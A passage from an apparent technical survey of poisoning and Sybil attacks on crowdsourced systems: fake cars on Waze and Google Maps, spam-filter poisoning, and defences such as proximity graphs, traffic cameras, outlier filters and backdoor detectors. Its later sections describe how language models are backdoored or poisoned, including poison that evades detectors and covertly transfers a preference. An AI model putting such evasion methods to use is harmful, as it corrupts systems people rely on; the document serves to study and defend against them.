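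Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) summarises what Weckert told a German newspaper about the trick and its limits. Each phone had its own SIM card and was running Google Maps navigation. The jam did not appear if the cart stopped, and Google Maps showed normal traffic again if a single vehicle drove past at normal speed.

That last detail means Google Maps cannot simply have been counting phones, since the 99 slow phones far outnumbered the one fast vehicle. It may have treated the cart as one vehicle, as it would need to do with a bus full of passengers. Or it may have given more weight to the fast car, because a slow phone could belong to a pedestrian or a cyclist, while a car at full speed shows that the road is open. Giving fast cars more weight would make it hard to create a false jam, but one fake fast car could then hide a real jam. These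 inferences rest on Weckert's description of what he saw, not on controlled tests like those of Wang and colleagues.

Weckert's evidence that real drivers changed course is even weaker. His own page describes the effect as "navigating cars on another route". In an interview excerpted in Street Art Utopia's *99 Smartphones On A Wagon Creates ‘Traffic Jams’ on Google Maps* (2022), he said he spent an hour or two at each spot and had a "subjective feeling" that traffic on the street had changed, but he did not count cars. If the street had to be empty for the trick to work, there may have been few cars to divert.

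Google took the 99-phone stunt as a joke and did not dispute that it had worked. Daring Fireball's *Faking a Traffic Jam on Google Maps With 99 Spare Phones* (2020) quotes the company as saying that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, but that "we haven't quite cracked traveling by wagon". Google added that creative uses of Maps helped it improve the product. Distinguishing cars from motorcycles is useful because a motorcycle slipping between stationary cars could otherwise make a real jam look like moving traffic.

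Others have since attacked Google Maps without a cart of phones. *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps* (2022), by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, also at KTH, deals with faking how busy places look. Söderhäll and colleagues count this attack among those that misled a commercial service about traffic using software instead of phones, with no device near the target.

Accepting data only from genuine phones would hinder the attack by Wang and colleagues, who ran 1,000 fake cars from one server, but all 99 of Weckert's phones would pass the check. They were real devices that reported their true location and speed, and Google was wrong only in inferring that they were in cars. The check would still have made the attacker's work much harder. Weckert needed more than a year to gather enough borrowed and rented phones for a single day, and then had to walk them down the street.

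## Device checks, meeting records and street cameras as defences for traffic maps

Waze let 1,000 fake cars onto its map from a single server because it checked almost nothing about them. An operator can most easily check the account or device behind a report, which online services have long experience of doing. Verifying that a phone has ever been near other people's phones is harder. The operator needs evidence from outside the app to confirm that a road is really congested.

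### Checks on the account and the phone

Wang and colleagues went through the checks available to Waze and found a weakness in each.

| Check | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Email address | Attackers create accounts automatically or buy them in bulk |
| Text-message code | Online services supply temporary phone numbers |
| CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop programs) | It distracts drivers, and paid workers solve the puzzles in real time |
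| IMEI (a handset's unique number) | Public databases and generators supply plausible numbers |
| Sensor fingerprint (tiny manufacturing flaws in a phone's motion sensors) | Accuracy falls quickly among large numbers of phones, such as 100,000 |
| Internet address | Attackers can connect through an ordinary mobile data plan |

Several of these checks rely on values that the phone sends, so an attacker who controls the phone, or imitates one with a program, can send whatever the operator expects. The checks still have some value, because an attacker who needs a thousand working phone numbers has to pay for them. In 2014, Waze accepted invented email addresses, which are free.

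An operator can also look for contradictions between a phone's GPS position and its motion sensors, compass, nearby mobile masts and internet address, as Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*. A program that invents a car would then have to invent matching values for all of them. That is more work, but the attacker only has to do it once for the whole fleet of fake cars. They also suggest verifying each handset number and SIM card with the companies that issued them. This would stop invented numbers, but it would require several companies to share private customer data.

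### What Waze changed

The fake cars could be used to track people as well as to create jams. Waze showed each user the drivers nearby, so a program could follow a real person from home to work. Most of the changes Waze is known to have made after the researchers contacted it concerned this tracking.

Wang and colleagues told Waze about their work before they first wrote it up in November 2014. In October 2015 they noticed that the app now sent positions only while the user was driving and hid where trips began and ended. Waze said in its documentation that this was to save energy. The change cut the position data available to an attacker by a factor of nearly ten.

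A news story about the tracking spread widely in April 2016, and Waze responded the next day. SlashGear's *Waze* quotes the company as saying new safeguards would "prevent ghost riders from affecting system behavior", and that it was deliberately limiting public discussion of the details. One visible change was that the app now encoded its messages to the server in a form people could not read. Wang and colleagues recognised the encoding as a standard Google format, decoded it within a day and confirmed that their attack still worked. Later that year, Splinter's *The trick that let hackers keep tracking Waze users* reported on the continued tracking.

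From May 2016, the researchers worked directly with Waze. Waze began requiring a text-message code before the app would show identifying details of nearby users, but the researchers passed that check with a temporary number. At their urging, Waze also stopped sending out usernames and the exact time each account was opened, which had served as a permanent identifier. The researchers then found it very difficult to follow anyone across several trips. This change probably held up better than the others because it did not depend on anything the attacker's phone sent.

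There is much less evidence about false traffic. Wang and colleagues describe retesting the tracking but not the false jams. In 2025 Söderhäll and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no commercial navigation app had adopted any method to prevent or detect Sybil attacks. Waze keeps its safeguards private, so outside researchers can't be sure of this. According to Sophos' *How to prevent snoops from stalking you in Waze with ghost drivers* (2016), Waze said that no similar attack had happened in the real world without the participants' knowledge. But Waze had not blocked the researchers' experiments in two years, so it may also have missed attacks by other people.

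### Genuine phones that send false data

App attestation is a stronger check than any in the table. A phone holds a secret key in its hardware that the owner cannot easily copy. When the app contacts the server, the phone uses this key to sign a statement that the request comes from an unmodified copy of the app on a real device. The server verifies the signature before accepting the data. A program on a rented server has no such key, so the attacker has to go back to using phones.

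Related checks seem to have helped protect other crowdsourced maps, the databases of Wi-Fi router locations kept by Google and Apple. Phones supply the data as people use them, and the databases let a phone work out its position from the routers it detects. *WILD Attack* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) states that sending invented reports straight to such databases has become largely impractical. It credits stricter checks on the source of each report and certificate pinning, in which an app accepts only the genuine server's certificate. Pinning makes it harder for an attacker to read the app's messages and learn to imitate them.

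Zhu and colleagues still got false data into Google's and Apple's databases by deceiving real phones. They programmed a cheap radio board to broadcast the identifiers of five routers that did not exist, and left three ordinary phones to detect them and report their location. Google's database listed the invented routers after 10 to 14 days and Apple's after about a week. Five real, brand-new routers took almost the same time to appear, so the databases apparently treated true and false reports alike. The group then broadcast the identifiers of routers that were operating somewhere else. Google moved those routers to the false location after 11 days of false reports, while Apple deleted them within three days. Both databases still had these errors four weeks after the false reports stopped.

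These phones would have passed attestation, since they were genuine devices running the normal software. Attestation verifies the device and the app but not the surroundings they measure. For a traffic map, the equivalent attack is to transmit false GPS signals to real phones. Raponi and colleagues describe, but did not test, such an attack on a crowd in Rome, which makes hundreds of innocent people's phones report that they are on one street in Manhattan. A simple rule could catch the crudest version, because the whole crowd would appear to cross the Atlantic in an instant.

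### Recording which phones have met

Wang and colleagues wanted a defence that needed no new hardware, so they proposed recording which phones had physically met, because a program that invents a position cannot drive past a real car. Verifying every phone's location directly would have meant altering mobile masts across whole countries or putting tamper-proof location chips in every handset.

A meeting would work as follows:

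1. Waze's server picks two phones that report being within about 80 metres of each other.
2. It tells one of them to broadcast a Wi-Fi network with a random name that the server has just made up.
3. The other phone scans for networks and sends back the name it finds.
4. If the name is right, the server records a link between the two accounts. Further meetings make the link stronger.

The team tested the radio part with two phones in two cars. On a highway at about 65 mph, the second phone picked up the name 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. A scan took only a second or two, and users would not have to do anything. Each phone would need to repeat the process perhaps only every few months.

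Over time the links form a network that Wang and colleagues call a proximity graph. Honest drivers meet one another often, so their part of the graph becomes dense. Fake cars can link freely to each other because the attacker controls both ends. But they can link to honest drivers only through a real phone that the attacker carries, so only a few links join them to everyone else, however many fake cars there are.

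An algorithm called SybilRank, which other researchers developed for social networks, looks for this bottleneck. It starts from a few trusted places, such as hotels whose public Wi-Fi has a known location. A phone that contacts Waze through the hotel's Wi-Fi while reporting a matching GPS position gets a link to that place. SybilRank then gives the trusted places a fixed amount of trust and spreads it along the links in a small number of steps. At each step, the trust that account *v* receives is

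T_new(v) = Σ T_old(u) · w(u,v) / W(u)

where the sum covers every account *u* linked to *v*, w(u,v) is the strength of that link, and W(u) is the total strength of all *u*'s links. In other words, each account divides its trust among its neighbours in proportion to how often it has met them. At the end, the algorithm divides each account's trust by its total link strength, so that busy drivers don't outrank quiet ones merely by meeting more people. The accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

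Suppose an attacker's one real phone has met 20 honest drivers and also vouches for 999 fake accounts, with every link equally strong. It divides the trust it receives 1,019 ways, so each fake gets less than a thousandth of it. The number of steps must also be limited, because trust that kept spreading for long enough would even out across the whole graph, leaving the fakes as trusted as the honest drivers.

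### A thousand fakes in a simulated graph

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic graph because they knew of no suitable public record of who meets whom on the road and thought collecting one from Waze would invade people's privacy. They simulated 10,000 normal users, a small number of whom met many more people than the rest did. They then added 1,000 fake accounts and ran SybilRank from ten trusted points.

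They scored the results by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the algorithm ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. When all the fakes connected through one real phone, the AUC stayed above 0.983, even if that phone had 50,000 links to honest users. The attacker needed about 500 real phones to bring it down to 0.5. With 1,000 accounts, that is only two per phone, which removes most of the benefit of faking cars.

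Small groups were harder to find. With 20 fakes behind one very well-connected phone, the AUC was 0.90, which means that, on average, about 1,000 of the 10,000 honest users looked more suspicious than a given fake. An operator who suspended accounts starting with the most suspicious would remove many real drivers before finding most of the fakes. The Technion students had needed only 15 cars to create their false jam on a campus.

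Wang and colleagues suggest a milder response for honest drivers with low scores, such as people who have just installed the app. Waze could give their speed reports less weight until they have passed another user, which might take a single trip. That seems workable in a city. In the countryside, honest drivers might go weeks without passing another user, and giving their reports less weight would leave the map with even less data on the roads where one fake car is already enough to create a false jam.

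The attacker's phones can also form real links. Weckert's 99 phones in a handcart could have formed links with any passer-by running the app. A link is evidence only that two phones were once near each other, so an attacker could drive a few phones around for a month, collect genuine links, and then report false positions from home. The proximity graph therefore limits how many fake cars one person can run, but it does not verify their reports.

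### Many accounts behind one phone

The figure of 500 phones is based on the assumption that each account meeting honest drivers needs its own phone, which may be too favourable to the defence. The network name in the meeting test is a string of characters, so a real phone that picks it up could pass it over the internet to any number of fake accounts that claim to be in the same car. Each could then send it back as proof of a meeting. Unless Waze limited how many accounts could answer from one spot, a single phone might earn direct links for all of them.

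*Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification* (Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, 2024) describes a later protocol that tries to detect accounts that share a phone. New users must prove their presence over Bluetooth before the service accepts their data. In each round, a server randomly picks half the phones in a small area to broadcast while the rest listen and measure each signal's strength. Signal strength falls with distance *d* roughly as 1/d^α, where α depends on the surroundings. If two listeners pick up the same broadcast, the ratio of their measurements depends only on their distances from the sender.

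Suppose a phone is 10 metres from one listener and 20 metres from the other, and α is 2. The nearer listener measures a signal four times as strong. If the phone broadcasts in turn for six accounts, all six produce a ratio of four, while a phone halfway between the listeners produces a ratio of one. The server gives penalty points to accounts whose ratios match and rejects those with too many. It then discounts measurements from the rejected accounts, since an attacker's phones may have reported false measurements of honest users' phones.

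In simulations of up to 100 users in a circle 70 metres across, the method separated fake accounts from genuine ones even when 45% of the accounts were fake. Eryonucu and Papadimitratos did not test it with real phones on a street, where people and vehicles would block some of the signals. The server also has to wait until enough users are present, because an attacker could easily outnumber a handful of newcomers. The method is therefore of little use on an empty road.

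The method might have caught Weckert's cart, because 99 phones in one pile would produce almost the same ratios. The phones of passengers sitting close together on a bus might also produce almost the same ratios. Eryonucu and Papadimitratos accept that each real phone can still register if the attacker spreads the phones out.

### Why a map needs evidence from outside

All these defences rely on information that phones send. Suppose an attacker's accounts are the only ones on a street, and they report exactly the speeds of a real queue. No calculation on those speeds can then distinguish the false jam from a real one. Honest drivers on the street would contradict the false reports, but a convincing false jam diverts many of them.

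An attacker with enough fake cars can get past a filter for unusual speeds by making their readings form a normal-looking cluster. Söderhäll and colleagues give the example of Sboing, a navigation service that discards readings far from the rest.

The operator needs an independent check, which a second source of data does not always provide. For example, an app that checked a phone's GPS position against a Wi-Fi location database would be comparing one set of crowdsourced reports with another, and Zhu and colleagues showed that outsiders can corrupt the Wi-Fi database too. Raponi and colleagues suggest using equipment that a city owns, such as sensors in traffic lights and street lamps or devices that count passing axles.

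### Counting cars in Manhattan

A group at Columbia University built a check of this kind from New York's existing traffic cameras. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, August 2026) compared vehicle counts from the cameras with a commercial traffic feed from the navigation company TomTom. An image-recognition model counts the vehicles in the cameras' small, grainy still images every 15 seconds. The TomTom feed gives the current speed on each stretch of road as a fraction of its free-flowing speed. Subtracting that fraction from one gives a congestion score, where 0 means free-flowing and 1 means stationary.

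Vehicle counts and speeds are not directly comparable, so for each camera the group used past data to learn how much congestion TomTom normally reports at a given vehicle count. The residual is the reported congestion minus the congestion predicted from the count. A large positive residual means that the map shows more congestion than the camera supports.

One odd reading could be noise, so the test adds up residuals over a period of time:

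A(t) = (1/h) · Σ max(0, z − k)

Here *z* is the residual, scaled to the camera's usual variation, and *k* is an allowance for noise. The sum covers a recent window of readings, and *h* is a threshold learned from the camera's behaviour before the attack. The system raises an alarm when A exceeds 1.2. If *k* is 0.5, *h* is 1 and the last four residuals are 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, the first counts as zero and the others add 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. A is then 1.5, which triggers an alarm, although no single reading would have done so.

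Tavori and colleagues simulated attacks by altering recorded data, without attacking a live navigation service or sending it fake vehicles. They took recordings from 21 to 29 April 2025 and added a fixed amount to the congestion score from 26 April onwards, leaving the camera counts unchanged. On 223 cameras, the system detected 18.8% of the attacks that added 0.01, 91.5% of those that added 0.05, and about 99% of those that added 0.10. Many of the misses at 0.05 were near the Queensboro Bridge.

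The group calls an addition of 0.05 moderate, but it is a slowdown of only 1.5 mph on a street where traffic normally flows at 30 mph. The false jams on Waze were much larger. On a residential street with a 25 mph limit, Waze showed a jam when speeds fell below 15 mph, a change of about 0.4 on this scale. An attack strong enough to divert drivers should therefore be easier to detect than any in the test.

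The timing was less realistic, because the added congestion stayed in place for days, while the Technion students' jam faded about 20 minutes after their cars stopped. The system smooths its data over many minutes to reduce noise, so a brief attack might end before the alarm. The detection rates don't address this, because they measure how many cameras raised an alarm, not how soon.

The test also ignores negative residuals, so it would not detect fast fake cars hiding a real jam. Raponi and colleagues think such an attack could steer people into a blocked street. An attacker who inflated the traffic feed while the system was still learning what was normal could also make later false jams look ordinary. The Technion students had done something similar when they drove their cars fast before slowing them down.

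### False alarms and blind spots

Tavori and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, which makes the 91.5% detection rate hard to interpret, because a system that raised an alarm every day on every camera would detect all the attacks. At two example intersections, the score was lower without the attack than with it. But the group had removed 42 of the 265 usable cameras because their data was unstable, with gaps or erratic counts that could trigger false alarms. Removing them is reasonable in a first test, but it makes the remaining cameras look more reliable than the full network.

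Even if each of the 223 cameras gave only one false alarm a month, the operator would have about seven a day to investigate. Someone would have to look at the pictures each time, because a badly placed delivery van or a dirty lens could also make the count differ from the feed.

For streets without a working camera, the group proposes using the nearest ones. If the map shows a jam but none of the surrounding cameras shows heavy traffic, the jam is suspicious. To test this, they treated each camera in turn as missing and checked whether at least one of its five nearest neighbours was busy whenever it was. According to the paper's summary, this worked in 96.68% of the locations tested. That figure matches the result for the median camera, whose neighbours missed 3.32% of its busy periods. The average was higher, at 8.67%, and about 15% of cameras had more than a fifth of their busy periods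 missed. The worst results were often for cameras near bridges and tunnels, where the traffic comes from outside Manhattan.

These figures concern real traffic, so they suggest that the method would seldom mistake a real jam for a false one, but they do not show how often it would catch an attack. An attacker could wait for rush hour, when at least one of five neighbouring cameras will often show heavy traffic and a false jam in the middle would therefore look genuine.

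### The price of a fake car

Device checks, attestation and meeting records all make each fake identity harder to create, but how much protection this gives depends on how many identities an attack needs. In the simulated attacks on groups of drivers in Ingolstadt, Söderhäll and colleagues had between 14 and 151 fake vehicles on the road at once. A program can create that many in minutes. If each one required a real phone, the larger attacks would need more phones than Weckert gathered in over a year, though a determined shopkeeper could still gather enough for the smallest. On an empty road, a single car is enough, so making additional identities harder to create doesn't help.

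Weckert's phones were genuine and correctly reported how fast they were moving, but a street camera would have shown a man with a handcart and no queue of cars. To fool both the phone data and the cameras, an attacker has to put real vehicles on the street or tamper with the cameras. Court-Dobson (2026) describes how Israel exploited Iran's traffic cameras before the strike that killed Ali Khamenei in February 2026. Obtaining information from a camera is different from falsifying its pictures, but the case suggests that a city's cameras may be within an attacker's reach.

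Cameras are also concentrated on busy city streets, where device checks are most useful because an attacker needs many fake cars to outnumber the real ones. The remote road in Texas has neither protection, although a false jam there would delay hardly anyone. Even in Manhattan, a camera alarm only identifies the street. To find the accounts that created the false jam and stop them from creating another on a street without a camera, the operator still needs to know which phones sent the reports.

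## Spam filters and the evidence on anomaly detection

Spam filters are an early example of systems that learn from users. They retrain on incoming mail and on people's clicks on "spam" and "not spam". Spammers write much of that mail and can open accounts to click with, so they can supply training data too. An email provider can't check this data the way a city can check a traffic map against its street cameras, because whether a message is unwanted depends on the person who receives it.

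### How SpamBayes scored words

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used a public collection of email to test attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter about once a week on all the mail its staff receive. They also assumed that the attacker can send messages to the staff, but that the organisation assigns the labels and correctly marks every attack message as spam.

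SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the fraction of spam messages in the training mail that contain the word, and h(w) is the same fraction for legitimate messages. If half the training mail is spam, P(w) is the fraction of messages containing the word that are spam. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, since two or three occurrences are weak evidence. To judge a new message, it combines up to 150 of the most informative word scores into one number. It labels the message legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise.

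Suppose the training mail has 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and "escrow" appears in five legitimate messages and no spam, so its spam score is 0. If the attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.95. The same number of messages containing "meeting", a common word that appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam ones, would raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack works mainly through uncommon words because few legitimate messages contain them. Similarly, a single fake car could make Waze show a traffic jam where no real drivers were passing.

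### A dictionary sent as spam

In the most effective practical attack that Nelson and colleagues tested, each message contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings that a dictionary leaves out. They added 101 of these messages to 10,000 others, so the attacker controlled about 1% of the training mail. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. People who keep losing real mail are likely to turn the filter off, and then they see the spammer's advertisements.

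The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined. A limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack, although the attacker could have responded by sending more, shorter messages.

Blocking one particular message, a form of targeted poisoning, takes much less text. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam full of a competitor's name, products and staff, so that the filter hides the competitor's bid. The customer might never notice. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 target messages, using 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000. Guessing only 30% of the words in a target message was enough to change the message's classification in 60% of cases.

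### Mass "not spam" reports at Gmail

Spammers have tried the opposite on Gmail, making spam look legitimate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research, according to the announcement of his talk *How to Successfully Harness Machine Learning to Combat Fraud and Abuse*, so he was in a position to know. But he gives no figures for the number of reports or their effect on the filter, so his account is good evidence that people attack feedback signals in practice, but not that they succeed.

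The attacker in the SpamBayes study supplied only the text of messages. A spammer can also supply the label by sending a message to accounts they control and clicking "not spam".

Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight.
- Run the new filter alongside the old one on the same mail before release, and look at how many decisions have changed.
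- Keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly.

The limit on contributions is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and Bursztein himself says such limits have helped create a busy black market in accounts. The golden dataset is an independent check as long as spammers cannot influence it, but it covers only the kinds of mail someone thought to include.

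He also warns against penalising anyone based directly on user feedback. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking in the app stores. If enough complaints automatically removed an app or blocked a sender, attackers could file false ones against competitors.

### Reject on negative impact

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence that measures the damage each message would do if the filter trained on it. They call it reject on negative impact:

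1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the filter's initial mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate message.
3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Discard the candidate if adding it does enough harm.

The defence caught every dictionary message in the test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, each dictionary message made the filter fail on at least 6.8 more legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The gap is clear, but the test was small. With no false alarms in 120 messages, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which would be a lot of mail at a large provider. The group did not test whether the defence would reject legitimate messages.

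It also missed the attacks on a single future message. The words in a competitor's bid seldom appear in 50 randomly chosen test messages, so accuracy on those messages barely changes. A home-repair chatbot would have the same problem if its test questions never mentioned sealant. To detect targeted poisoning this way, the company needs test questions on the subject under attack, which it usually doesn't know.

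The procedure takes ten training runs per candidate message, or 100,000 runs for 10,000 messages. That is practical when training means counting the words in about 20 messages, but not when it means updating a large language model. The procedure also works partly because the training sets are tiny. One message out of 21 has a visible effect, but one out of 10,000 usually would not, so an attacker could try to spread the damage across many messages that each have little effect.

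The test messages must also be trustworthy. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a company with plenty of it could train on that data alone.

### Discarding outliers

Since testing the effect of every item takes so much computation, many defences check only whether an item looks unusual. A distance-based filter represents each example as a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs. It averages the examples that share a label to find their centre, then discards, say, the 5% furthest from it. Another version discards examples that are far from their nearest neighbours.

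Distance from the centre is a weak test when examples have many features. Suppose 10,000 independent features each typically vary by 1 unit around their average. The small differences add up, so an honest example lies about 100 units from the centre (the square root of 10,000), and the filter has to allow that distance. An attacker can therefore place examples 100 units out in one direction, where honest examples rarely go beyond 2 or 3. If 3% of the data is placed there, the average moves 3 units in that direction, although no item is unusually far from the centre.

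Koh and colleagues designed poison to pass five filters, including the two just described. The other three measured distance along the line between the two labels' centres, how badly a model fitted each example, and how far an example departed from the main patterns in the data. The researchers searched for the most damaging examples that stayed within the filters' limits, and placed the poison in tight clusters so that each poisoned example had close neighbours. Clustering weakens the attack little. For the simple classifiers in the study, they proved that copies of two examples, one per label, can match the effect of any more varied set of poison, provided the filter's limits stay fixed.

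Each filter removed 5% of the examples with each label. The table gives the error rates before the attack and after the attacker added 3% poison, with the most effective filter in place.

| Task | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Enron email: spam or legitimate | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews: positive or negative | 12% | 29% |
| Photos: dog or fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten digits: 1 or 7 | 0.7% | No appreciable change |

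The email classifier had 4,137 training messages, so 3% was only about 124. In the same study, older attacks that were not designed to evade filters all failed. The filters did stop the attacks on the handwritten digits, where earlier work had proved that no attack of this size could do much damage. Koh and colleagues suspect that the email and film-review data were easier to attack because they had more features and less clearly separated labels.

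The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages, including access to the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. When the defender trained differently from what the attacker expected, the filter based on poor fit caught much more of the poison, but the other filters did not. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that did not have to correspond to readable sentences, so a person might have spotted them. Attacks that only changed labels did much less damage, which suggests that someone who can only vote has less power over a simple classifier than someone who also writes the text.

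### Spectral signatures

In the example with 10,000 features, the poison passes a distance filter but would be obvious if the data were projected onto the right direction. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a way to find that direction.

They first train a neural network on the suspect data. For every example with a given label, they take the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces, written R(x), and subtract the average list, R̄. They then calculate the direction *v* in which these lists vary most, and give each example *i* an outlier score:

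τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

Examples far out along that direction, on either side, score high. The method discards the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest. It depends on the original network having learned the backdoor. A trigger that reliably predicts a label helps the network classify images, so the later layers amplify it. Applying the same calculation directly to the images did not work.

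The tests used CIFAR-10, a collection with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. The triggers were small marks, such as a single coloured pixel. In one test, 500 poisoned images labelled "bird" made the network misclassify 89.8% of images carrying the mark. The filter removed all but seven of the poisoned images, and after retraining the rate was 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned images. In a test with 250 poisoned images, the filter missed 57, but the rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. In many of the other tests, it removed every poisoned image.

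The defender must set an upper limit on the amount of poison, because the method removes one and a half times that number of examples from each label, even if all the label's examples are clean. Small amounts of poison are also harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the average poisoned example and the average clean one is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ limits how widely each group spreads in any direction. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart to meet this condition. At 0.02%, or 200 items in a million, they must be about 173σ apart. The method can work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

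An attacker can also make poisoned examples resemble clean ones inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures filter against such poison, using 100 poisoned images for each pair of categories. The filter was given the poisoned category and flagged at least 100 images, so it could have caught all the poison. For most pairs it caught none, and at best it caught almost half.

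Researchers still use and adapt the method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) runs it separately on each participant's data in federated learning. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where backdoors worked every time with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Newer detectors against attackers who know them

Some poison passes common filters without being designed to. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on crowdsourced training examples. It set each to flag 2% of the data, the share of poison in the original mixture, and most configurations found no poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) examined poison that teaches a language model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data that the model fitted worst removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding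 half at random would. Refusing is easier to learn than writing a full answer, so the poison did not stand out as badly fitted.

More recent detectors have done much better. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that poison needs to work. A small set of examples has to push the model repeatedly in the same direction, so the same phrase may be attached to otherwise unrelated pictures. TraceGuard ranks pairs of images and text by several such signs and removes those that rank high on more than one. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed 98.4% of the poison on average and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of them, the attack then worked at most 1% of the time. In tests against attackers who knew exactly how it worked, TraceGuard sometimes failed to detect the poison. It also removed clean data when there was no poison.

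Other researchers examine the finished model as well as the data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which does both for models that summarise text, reports that its data filter found 90.4% of the poison when poison made up a tenth of the training data. This fell to 73.8% when an adaptive attacker made the poison's influence on the model look more ordinary. The check on the model itself still identified every poisoned model, although the average score of 8.1 was not far above the alarm threshold of 7.5.

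*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes an audit that doesn't need the training data. It compares a language model with the version from before the latest training. The audit first looks for the three tasks, out of 141 candidates, on which the two models' word predictions differ most. It then searches the new model's answers on those tasks for phrases that the old one never used, and raises an alarm if one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task. Across 216 poisoned models, the audit's score tended to rise with the strength of the attack, and the audit raised few false alarms on clean models.

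An attacker who knows about the audit could try to stay below the 60% threshold. The method would miss a seller who settled for a mention in one answer out of five, or one whose subject was not among the candidate tasks. But a company that regularly updates a chatbot already has the older model it needs for the comparison.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the worst result for data filters in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to love the United Kingdom and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the country, leaving examples such as a temperature conversion. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

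In that study, a filter that counted unusual words and another that used a language model as a judge both caught every example of a standard backdoor. Against the new attack, no version of either filter flagged more than 6% of the poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did no better than chance. After the judge with the full description had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 named the UK in answer to 56% of questions about its favourite things, compared with 50% after a tenth of the data was removed at random. Spectral signatures and several related methods also failed to stop the attack.

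However, most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, so the outlier methods had no clean majority to compare the poison with. Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The attack is therefore a serious threat to a company that buys a ready-made dataset, but a much smaller one to a chatbot that learns from millions of users, unless the attacker can supply a large share of the training data. Asking the trained models about their preferences raised suspicion in every test of the basic attack, compared with 30% of tests for an unpoisoned model. Asking worked much less well when the preference was hidden behind a backdoor.

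### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a company collects a million votes, edits and messages, 200 of them poisoned. Its detector catches 95% of the poisoned items (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 9,998 | 10,188 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,802 | 989,812 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1.9% of the flagged items are poisoned. The detector is accurate on both poisoned and honest items, but honest items outnumber poisoned ones 4,999 to one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02% for half the alarms to be correct. At TraceGuard's average rates, the detector would catch about 197 of the poisoned items and flag almost 54,000 honest ones.

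The company could have people check the 10,188 flagged items, but at a minute each that would take 170 hours, and a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a single vote for a sealant was sincere. Discarding everything flagged is much less work, and losing 1% of the honest data at random would hardly affect the model.

But the losses fall disproportionately on unusual users, because anomaly detectors flag what is rare. Li and colleagues note that unusual but honest examples can get extreme scores. On a home-repair chatbot, those might come from people who write in a minority language, restore old houses with uncommon materials, or have just joined. Suppose one such group contributes 10,000 of the million items and accounts for half the false alarms. Even with an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would discard half of everything the group had sent. The chatbot, which already served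 these people worst, would then learn the least about them.

Giving flagged items less weight instead of discarding them would soften this, but it would also leave the poison with more influence. An attacker could also exploit the filter by using poison that makes the defender discard particularly useful honest data, a possibility that Koh and colleagues mention but did not test. If a sealant maker could make honest praise for a competitor look suspicious, it might not need to get any praise for its own product past the filter.

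## Phone keyboards and the evidence on robust aggregation

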